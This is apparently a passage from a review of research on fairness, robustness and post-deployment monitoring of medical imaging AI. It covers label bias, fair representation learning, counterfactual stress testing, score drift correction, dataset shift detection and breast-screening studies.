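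In the Alzheimer's example, the model predicts patients' outcomes from brain MRI scans. Older patients have the disease more often, and this will be true in any clinic that uses the model. The difference is therefore fair, and standard training is appropriate. If the model can't estimate age well from the scan, developers might supply the patient's age separately. Training the model to ignore age would discard a risk factor that doctors use.

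The dermatology model predicts biopsy results from photographs of skin lesions. Here too, the disease is more common in one group's data, but this is because the dataset includes only patients who can reach a clinic. The difference would disappear with equal access, so the paper treats it as unfair. A standard model would learn the distorted prevalence and overdiagnose or underdiagnose some groups. Possible remedies include collecting more data and resampling the existing data.

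Suppose that in both datasets 30% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease. A perfect model would flag 30% and 10%. It would satisfy equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates. It would fail demographic parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group. For Alzheimer's disease, demographic parity would penalise a correct model. For the skin lesions, it may be the better metric, because the share with the disease should be the same in both groups once access is equal.

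The 30% and 10% figures don't show which case applies. Opposing causal explanations can fit the same data equally well and call for opposite remedies, so choosing a remedy or a metric always involves a causal and an ethical assumption. The paper's title refers to this argument with a play on the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no method is best at every problem.

Some unfair disparities may have no good algorithmic remedy. Jones and colleagues doubted that anything short of better data would reliably fix differences in presentation. If the labels cause the disparity, developers may have to relabel the images under one consistent policy.

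### When wrong labels produce a gap

Wrong labels in one group do not always lead to unequal performance. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, showed that the effect depends on separability, or how accurately a network can tell the groups apart from the image alone. Their argument starts from a basic rule of probability:

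p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) p(a | x).

The prediction for image x is an average of the predictions for each group, weighted by the probability that the image comes from that group.

In a hypothetical dataset, two groups have equal size and disease prevalence, but a quarter of the second group's sick patients are labelled as healthy. Images that show unmistakable disease therefore always have a positive label in the first group, but only 75% of the time in the second. If the model can tell the groups apart, it outputs 1 for these images in the first group and 0.75 in the second. If it can't, it outputs the average, 0.875, for these images in both groups.

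At a threshold of 0.8, the model that separates the groups misses these patients in the second group, while the model that cannot separate the groups misses none. At 0.9, the model that cannot separate the groups misses the disease in both. Because it then performs equally badly for both, an audit that checks only for gaps between the groups would not detect the problem.

To see how much separability varies in practice, Jones and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' sex, age band, race or skin type in five datasets. The table shows the AUC for each of the eleven combinations.

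| Dataset | Images | Sex | Age | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Retina | 0.642 | 0.812 | – |
| HAM10000 | Skin | 0.723 | 0.803 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin | – | – | 0.891 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

They then relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. For each combination, they trained ten disease models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested them all against the original labels. Where separability was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. Above 0.9, accuracy in the mislabelled group fell further as separability rose. The other group was mostly unharmed, but when they mislabelled women in MIMIC-CXR, accuracy fell significantly for men too. They think the model had learned separate rules for each sex, which left it with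 less data for men.

These results fit the theory, but the combinations above 0.9 are exactly those that use chest X-rays, so the type of image or the size of the dataset could explain part of the pattern. A non-significant result is also weak evidence of safety in a dataset as small as PAPILA.

In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, including Glocker, avoided this problem by comparing groups within one dataset. They trained networks to classify the breast tissue in 192,090 mammograms as dense or non-dense. They grouped the images either by scanner manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly (AUC 1.00), or randomly into thirds, which it could not tell apart (AUC 0.50). In one group at a time, they relabelled as non-dense 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four density categories.

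The team set each threshold to give a 10% false positive rate on the validation set. The validation labels were either correct or wrong in the same way as the training labels. The table shows the true positive rate for the mislabelled group, always measured against the original labels.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No wrong labels | Wrong in training only | Wrong in training and validation |
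|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

Wrong validation labels do harm because they make correctly flagged dense breasts count as false positives. Bringing the measured false positive rate down to 10% then requires a higher threshold, which makes the model miss more dense breasts. When the mislabelled group was a random third, the true positive rate fell to about 0.83 in all three groups, so there was again no gap to detect.

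Correcting the validation labels almost completely restored performance for Hologic and the random third. It improved performance only slightly for Fujifilm and GE, because the threshold depends mainly on the majority. A team that can check only some of its labels should probably start with the validation set, but a small, recognisable group also needs correct training labels. Stanley and colleagues assumed that the original labels were right, and they have not yet repeated the test with demographic groups.

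The pattern also appears in segmentation. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), separability determined whether badly drawn outlines in one group lowered performance only for that group or overall.

### Removing information about the group

Fair representation learning (FRL) aims to stop a model from encoding group membership. In a common version, a second network predicts the patient's group from the model's features, and training adjusts the features until it no longer can.

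Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, a paper for the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, defined two things that users want from FRL. It is *effective* if it removes group information that standard training (ERM) would have encoded. It is *harmless* if its features contain as much information about the test labels as the whole image does. In symbols, where R is a model's features and I(A; R) is the amount of information that R gives about A,

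effective: I(A; R_ERM) > I(A; R_FRL) = 0 in the training data;

harmless: I(Y; R_FRL) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A) in the test data.

They proved that FRL cannot be both if the training and test data have the same distribution. A well-trained standard model encodes only what helps it predict the label, so if it encodes group information, the training data are biased. The features that FRL produces can depend only on X_Z, so they lose nothing only if X_A adds nothing in the test data. In that case the test data are unbiased, so their distribution must differ from that of the training data.

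The proof assumes that the image divides into X_Z and X_A, and that standard training ignores useless information. The second assumption is doubtful, since even a network trained only on everyday photographs produces features that reveal a patient's race. Jones and colleagues accept that a model with too little data might retain useless group information, and that FRL might then help it learn. The part of the proof about whether FRL is harmless doesn't need the second assumption, because if group features help to predict the label in the test data, removing them always loses useful information.

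The team compared FRL with standard training on the same eleven combinations, in 660 training runs. On the unaltered data, FRL was no better for either group in any combination, and sometimes worse. They then created three biased versions of the training data by blurring, deleting or mislabelling half of one group's positive images, and tested the models on unaltered images. FRL helped the disadvantaged group when the images were blurred (a presentation disparity) and separability was high. It gave little benefit for the other two biases, and at low separability it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups.

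This experiment does not support the suggestion in *No Fair Lunch* that FRL could remedy unfair differences in prevalence. The result for presentation is more encouraging than that paper predicted, but blurring is a crude substitute for real differences in how a disease looks between patients.

### Do corrections survive in a new hospital?

The impossibility result does not apply if a model moves to a hospital with different patients or scanners. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this case with 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR, using standard training and five alternatives, two of them forms of FRL.

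Several corrections worked on patients from the same dataset. Standard models for detecting an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100, and FRL and a reweighting method could close this gap with a similar AUC. But for "no finding", fairer models had lower precision and larger differences in calibration between groups. If a model is calibrated, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the condition, for example.

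The team then tested the models on five other chest X-ray datasets. Models with a higher AUC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a higher AUC on the other datasets, but fairness was much less consistent. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the correlation was positive but weak.

FRL nevertheless had the smallest average fairness gap across 42 external tests. Choosing the model that encoded the least group information also led to smaller gaps than choosing the one that was fairest on MIMIC-CXR. These results are the strongest evidence for FRL, and they are compatible with the proof because the test data had changed. But a gap can narrow because the better-served group does worse. Yang and colleagues considered only models whose AUC on MIMIC-CXR was close to that of the best standard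 model, which limits this risk but does not remove it. Only one of the external datasets recorded race, so the evidence is weaker for race than for age and sex.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, suggest why FRL can help despite its theoretical problems. If a model's features contain no group information, it must flag the same share of every group. With disease prevalences of 30% and 10% in two groups, the groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, however clearly the images show the disease. But none of the methods they tested removed all the group information, and they suggest that the benefits in earlier studies came from partial removal.

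In one test, they trained models to detect fluid in the lungs (oedema) on CheXpert after deleting half of the positive scans of women. With standard training, sex could be predicted from the models' representations with an AUC of 0.98. Fair representation learning (FRL) reduced this to 0.62. The AUC for oedema barely changed (0.84 to 0.83), and the gap in error rates between the sexes fell from 0.10 to 0.05. But the gap in calibration rose from 0.01 to 0.10, so the error in average predicted risk was ten percentage points larger for one sex than for the other.

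A second version of FRL removes group information only among patients with the same label, which allows for differences in prevalence between groups. It reduced the gap in error rates to 0.02, with a calibration gap of 0.07. Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer the first version, and recommend keeping as much group information as is needed for accurate and fair predictions.

### Choosing which groups to correct for

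Most corrections also require defining groups, and the group with the visible disadvantage may be the wrong choice. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which Glocker co-wrote, starts with a real chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex had not helped. Other researchers later found that the model used chest drains and ECG wires to predict disease, and that men and women had them at different rates.

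Alloula and colleagues recreated the problem with CheXpert scans. They chose training images in which patients with a pacemaker usually had a pleural effusion. Predicting effusion from the pacemaker alone was correct for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. A standard model was 90% accurate on similar images but only 66% accurate on test images where pacemakers and effusion were unrelated. The team built comparable versions of three other datasets and tried four corrections on each.

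Grouping patients by the characteristic with the visible gap, which was sex in the X-rays, reduced performance in 10 of 16 experiments. Grouping by both the shortcut and the label, for example by pacemaker and effusion, generally improved performance. Averaged over two reweighting methods, the original accuracy gap was 0.064 without correction, 0.072 after grouping by the visible characteristic and 0.032 after grouping by the shortcut and the label. The training data already had equal numbers of each sex, so balancing by sex left the shortcut in place.

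The experiments covered only shortcuts, and the researchers knew the cause because they had created it. A hospital would first have to find the pacemakers, and its records may not mention them.

Some decisions, such as whether to collect more data from a group, need less causal knowledge. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025), the team varied one group's share of the training data from 0 to 100%. A model for MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on any. A skin image model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source. Adding data from a group tended to matter more when the pretrained model's features already separated that group from the others. A developer can measure this separation before paying for new scans, but the measurement won't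 show whether the labels are wrong.

### What if nobody knows the cause?

The main objection to the three-step framework is that few developers can complete the first two steps. Public datasets often include little information about who labelled the images or how patients came to be scanned, and people may disagree about which differences are fair. Even *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, which Jones co-wrote, describes causal frameworks as difficult to apply in practice.

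Jones and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty but answer that every method makes such assumptions. A team that equalises disease rates between racial groups assumes that the difference is spurious, while a team that uses standard training assumes that the difference will persist in the clinic. Jones and Glocker add in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) that assumptions should be "explicit and falsifiable", because a method with hidden assumptions can fail without anyone noticing.

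This is a good reason to doubt that standard training is neutral, but it doesn't tell a team which assumption to make. By the group's own argument, the training data often can't show which assumption is correct, so a team needs outside evidence to rule one out. Referral records could show whether some patients are less likely to reach a dermatology clinic, and a second reading of a sample of scans could reveal inconsistent labels. Alloula and colleagues suggest that without such evidence, it may be better not to attempt a correction. That avoids the harm of a badly chosen correction, but any unfair difference the model has learned will then affect patients.

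## Testing a model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards

A model that has passed a bias audit can still fail on a scanner that was missing from its test set. Developers can check this most directly by running the model on labelled images from that scanner, but a hospital may have few, especially for a rare disease. Glocker's group has built generative models that estimate how existing patients' scans would have looked on another machine, so developers can test a model on those images instead. For models already in use, the group has developed ways to detect a change in the incoming scans and, in some cases, to correct for it without new labels.

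### How to make a counterfactual image

A counterfactual image answers a question about one patient, such as how this X-ray would have looked if another scanner had taken it. The group's generators use a structural causal model, which adds equations to a causal diagram. For an image x, the equation is

x = f(pa, u),

where pa (for "parents") stands for the recorded causes of the image, such as the scanner, and u for everything else that shaped it, including the patient's anatomy.

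Judea Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps. Suppose a spot on a scan has a brightness of 70, and the scanner adds 20 to every reading. The first step, abduction, is to infer that 50 of the 70 comes from the patient. The second, action, is to replace the scanner with one that adds only 5. The third, prediction, is to recalculate the brightness, which gives 55.

For a real scan, f is a neural network. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a 2020 paper by Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, which implemented structural causal models with deep generative networks. In 2023, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues in the same group produced sharper images with a hierarchical variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a scan into latent variables at several scales, and its decoder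 rebuilds the scan from these variables and the recorded causes. To make a counterfactual, a researcher encodes the scan, changes the scanner label and decodes with the same latent variables.

There is usually no real image to compare a generated image with, so Monteiro and colleagues, also from Glocker's group, proposed three checks in 2023. Changing nothing should return the original image, as should changing the scanner and then changing it back. After a change of scanner, a separate classifier should detect the new scanner but no change in the patient's age or sex. A generator that fails these checks is faulty, though passing them does not guarantee that its images are right for the patient. Abdelsamea and colleagues write that the extent to which deep networks recover causal structure, and not just stable correlations, "remains largely unverified" in medical imaging.

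### Do counterfactual images predict real failures?

Two models with the same score on familiar data can perform very differently on unfamiliar data. Developers look for such differences with stress tests, which usually alter the brightness, contrast or sharpness of the test images. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out that training often includes similar alterations, so a model may pass these tests and still fail on a new scanner. They asked whether testing with counterfactual images would predict such failures better.

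They trained some classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the PadChest dataset, using images from only one of two scanner makes or from patients of only one sex. They trained others to sort mammograms from EMBED, an American dataset, into four breast density categories, using images from one scanner model. They used three architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer) and trained each one three times from different random starting points.

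The team tested each classifier on simple alterations of images like those it was trained on, on counterfactual versions of the same images, and on real images from the scanner or sex left out of its training. Results on the real images were the benchmark for the other two. The team matched the real images to the original ones by pneumonia status and age, or by breast density, so that differences in disease rates would not distort the comparison. For X-rays, it measured the change in average precision, which summarises how often a model's positive results are right across all thresholds. For mammograms, it measured the change in AUC. The table shows how well the changes on synthetic images correlated with the changes on real ones.

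| What changed | Correlation, counterfactual images | Correlation, best simple alteration | Counterfactuals got the direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Sex (chest X-ray) | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex (chest X-ray) | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | weaker | 96% |

Pneumonia models did worse on real scans from Philips machines and better on scans from the other make. Counterfactual images predicted both changes. Simple image alterations underestimated the drop and did not predict the improvement. On Philips scans, the predicted change was off by 0.017 on average with counterfactual images and by at least 0.041 with simple alterations.

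No method consistently tracked the real changes when the models moved to women's scans. On mammograms, counterfactuals underestimated the drop. The underestimate was largest for the Senograph 2000D scanner, where their average error was 0.031, against 0.033 for the best simple alteration. Simple alterations had a lower error than counterfactuals in two of the eleven comparisons. Blurring was slightly better for the second make of X-ray scanner (0.031 against 0.032), and all five alterations were better for the Lorad Selenia mammography scanner (0.004–0.006 against 0.007).

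The high correlations also don't show that the test can pick out the most robust model. The figure of 0.93 pools 18 results, nine for each scanner make, and performance generally fell on one make and rose on the other. A test could therefore score well just by distinguishing the two makes. Kendall's τ, which measures how often two lists rank a pair of results in the same order (1 is full agreement, 0 is chance), was only 0.49. A test that separated the makes perfectly but ranked the nine models on each at random would average about 0.53. So there is good evidence that counterfactuals can help a hospital predict whether a particular scanner will reduce performance, but little that they can show which of several models would be most robust to it. The result for sex is more promising on this point, with a τ of 0.70. The real results used for comparison are also noisy, because the X-ray test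 sets contained only 54 to 247 images with pneumonia.

The generator also needs images from the new scanner or patient group. Stammel and colleagues trained theirs on scans from every scanner and both sexes, without using diagnoses or any scans from the test patients. This saves a hospital the work of labelling, but the method can't test a model for a scanner that hasn't produced any images yet. Xing and colleagues needed less data because they adapted a generator already trained on another chest X-ray dataset. After training on 10% of the new dataset's training images, it could make controlled changes to a patient's apparent sex in an image.

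The causal diagram also assumes that scanner and sex each affect the image but not each other. If one scanner had mainly been used for sicker patients, the generator could learn signs of illness as part of how that scanner's images look. Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that when they change a patient's sex in an image, the change may include correlated cues of this kind.

The diagram is also so simple that it may have contributed little. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, distinguish causal generation, in which changing one attribute also updates whatever it causes, from methods that hold all other attributes fixed. In Stammel and colleagues' diagram, scanner and sex affect only the image, so both approaches would change only the chosen attribute. The experiment therefore tests the image generator more than causal reasoning.

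### Training with counterfactual images

Developers can also use these images to make a model less sensitive to the scanner. In contrastive learning, a network trains on unlabelled images and learns to give similar features to two altered versions of one scan and different features to different scans. The alterations are usually crops, rotations and colour changes. In *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues instead paired each scan with a counterfactual version from another scanner, which trains the network to disregard the scanner. On chest X-rays and mammograms, the resulting classifiers were more robust to acquisition shift than those from standard contrastive learning, especially on scanners that were rare in the training data.

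*Pixel-Level Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (Lafargue-Hauret, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to outlining the lungs on X-rays, where a pleural effusion can hide part of the lung. The team pretrained a network on about 60,000 PadChest images, then trained it on a small set of hand-drawn outlines. They had only 70 outlines in all for training and testing. The network's Dice score was 92.8% with counterfactual pretraining, 92.3% with a comparable method without counterfactuals and 87.1% with no pretraining. Scores varied by more than two points between test rounds, so the half-point advantage of counterfactuals could be chance. The benefit of pretraining is clearer and adds to the evidence that unlabelled images can help with segmentation.

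### Correcting scores after a scanner change

After a hospital starts using a model, a new scanner or software update can shift all of the model's scores, so the old threshold flags far too many patients or too few. In breast screening, the biopsy results that would reveal the problem are not available when the model processes the scan.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, proposed a correction that needs no diagnoses. The method takes a patient's score on the new scanner, finds its percentile among recent scores from that scanner, and replaces it with the score at the same percentile in a reference set from the old one:

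corrected score = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(score)),

where F gives the share of patients who score at or below a value. Suppose that the threshold is 0.6 and that 10% of the reference patients score above it. If 10% of patients on the new scanner score above 0.8, the method turns 0.8 into 0.6, and the model again flags 10%. The order of the scores doesn't change, so neither does the AUC.

The team set a cancer model's threshold on 3,221 screening cases from Hologic machines, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity, and then tested the model on three other makes. On IMS Giotto scanners, correction raised Youden's J from 0.295 to 0.651. On Siemens and GE scanners, J barely changed (0.599 to 0.594 and 0.644 to 0.640) because the correction rebalanced sensitivity and specificity by raising one about as much as it lowered the other. The Giotto scans were also the only ones from Hungary, so the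 patients differed as well as the scanner.

About 250 cases from a new scanner were enough to restore the balance, and results were stable with 500, which many screening sites collect within days. The team also simulated a software update that sharpened the images. They refitted the correction each week on the previous two weeks of scans, and the balance soon returned.

The method relies on the disease being about as common as before. If a model that flags 14% of patients moved to a clinic where 30% are ill, the correction would still make it flag 14%, so it would miss more than half of the sick patients even if every flag were right. If staff know the new prevalence, they can resample the reference set to match it. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when staff don't know why the scores have changed. The method also can't help if the new images make sick and healthy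 patients harder to tell apart. Automatic correction changes the output of an approved medical device, so the manufacturer would have to agree this with regulators in advance.

A study of another company's product suggests that the problem is real. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect care. They had set its threshold on 2016 data. In 2023 the system flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%, although the system's AUC was still 0.98. After the team raised the threshold by hand, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The rates also varied so much from week to week that the team warned that drift would be hard to spot in a population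 with so few cancers.

### Identifying the kind of shift

If a model suddenly flags twice as many patients, a new scanner may have raised the scores, or more of the patients may be ill. Realigning the scores is right if the scanner caused the change, but dangerous if more patients are ill. Correcting for prevalence when the scanner is the cause is also harmful, because the correction assumes more disease and raises the scores further, adding false alarms.

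Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a method to tell these cases apart without diagnoses. It begins with two statistical tests. One compares the model's recent outputs with its outputs on a reference set. The other compares the images themselves, using features from a network that learned from unlabelled pictures. It asks whether images are more alike within each set than between the two:

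difference = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

The two tests are sensitive to different kinds of change. With 250 mammography exams, the output test detected only 25% of scanner changes, while the image test detected at least 80% with nearly every network the team tried. On X-rays, the output test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women. The image test detected fewer than half of the changes in prevalence.

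If either test finds a difference, the method estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs, resamples the reference set to match it and compares the images again. If the difference has gone, the cause was prevalence shift. If it remains, the images have changed. In that case, the method also compares the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, prevalence has changed as well.

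Roschewitz and colleagues simulated shifts by resampling public datasets of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. With 500 images, the method identified 85% of prevalence shifts and, on average, 89% of scanner or site changes (using 250 exams for mammography). With 1,000 images, it identified 85% of cases where both kinds of shift occurred together, but only 75–79% for PadChest and EMBED.

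The method can't distinguish acquisition shift from population shift, since both change the images. The distinction matters because score realignment is designed only for acquisition shift, and a hospital would need its scanner and patient records to make it. The method also can't detect annotation shift, because it uses no labels. A statistically significant difference may be harmless, because the tests measure whether the data have changed, not whether the model has become less accurate. The false alarm rate was about 5% on most datasets, so a hospital that ran the check every week would get two or three false alarms a year.

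### Retrospective evidence from breast screening

Researchers have mostly run these methods on stored data. Glocker has also co-written clinical studies of Kheiron's breast-screening software, which are closer to practice but have commercial ties. The two main studies list Kheiron among the authors' affiliations, and the more recent one also lists Kheiron's new owner, DeepHealth. Glocker works part-time for DeepHealth, as Stammel and colleagues disclose.

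*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (the ARIES study) used records from three UK centres for 2017 to 2021. In UK screening, two people normally read each mammogram. The team simulated two workflows in which the software replaced the second reader, either whenever its decision matched the first reader's or only when both decisions were not to recall the woman. Otherwise, a second person read the scan as usual.

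The two simulated workflows reduced reading work by 42.5% and 39.6%. Both detected 8.0 cancers per 1,000 screens, compared with 8.1 for two human readers. Of the women recalled, 19.5% and 20.0% had cancer, compared with 18.6% for two human readers. Detection was marginally lower in every subgroup but within the study's 5% relative margin. The largest fall was in White women, from 9.9 to 9.6 per 1,000, while the rate in non-White women fell from 8.0 to 7.9.

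Only the London centre supplied data on ethnicity, and the main comparison combined Black, Asian and mixed or other groups, which could hide a gap affecting only one of them. Another commercial product estimated the women's breast density. The simulation could not count cancers that the software found in women whom the original readers had not recalled, so the small falls in detection partly result from its design.

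To estimate what the software might add, the team looked at 379 interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. The software had flagged 41.2% of the women's earlier mammograms, and 46.8% of those from women with dense breasts. The team calculated that using the software as an extra reader could find 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women. But a person still has to act on each flag. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a retrospective study of 50,000 women at two NHS centres, 22 readers settled disagreements between the AI and the first reader. They corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but also overruled it on some cancers that were found later.

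### Prospective evidence from breast screening

In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) tested the software as an extra reader at four sites of a Hungarian screening provider, which is also listed among the authors' affiliations. Two radiologists first read each mammogram without seeing the software's output. If they decided not to recall a woman but the software flagged her scan, an experienced radiologist reviewed it with the suspicious areas marked.

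| Phase | Women screened | Scans flagged for another look | Extra women recalled | Extra cancers found | Extra cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot, one site, 2021 | 3,746 | 396 | 6 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Wider pilot, four sites, 2021 | 9,112 | 1,024 | 22 | 13 | 1.4 |
| Routine use, 2022–23 | 15,953 | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 0.7 |

The wider pilot's figures include the first pilot's, so the total is 24 extra cancers among about 25,000 women. About a third of the 70 extra women recalled had cancer, compared with about a fifth of those recalled by the usual two readers. The records gave the type of 18 of the extra cancers, and 15 of those were invasive. In routine use, radiologists re-read 1,186 scans to find 11 extra cancers, or 108 scans for each, even though the sites had moved to a stricter threshold to limit the work. In a simulation, an even stricter threshold would have cut the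 re-reads to 457 and missed one of the 11 cancers.

This is stronger evidence than a simulation because women returned for tests and doctors confirmed the cancers. Each woman was also her own comparison, because the software was used only after the normal decision. Part of the benefit may come from having an expert read the scans a third time, since the study did not measure how many cancers the same radiologists would have found by re-reading scans chosen another way. Follow-up lasted only two to nine months, too short to show whether fewer cancers appeared between screening rounds.

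A randomised trial in Sweden has since addressed that question with another company's software and a different workflow. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that, among about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for the usual two readers. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results may not carry over to Kheiron's product or to other hospitals. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, reported an average AUC of 0.89, with a plausible range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting.
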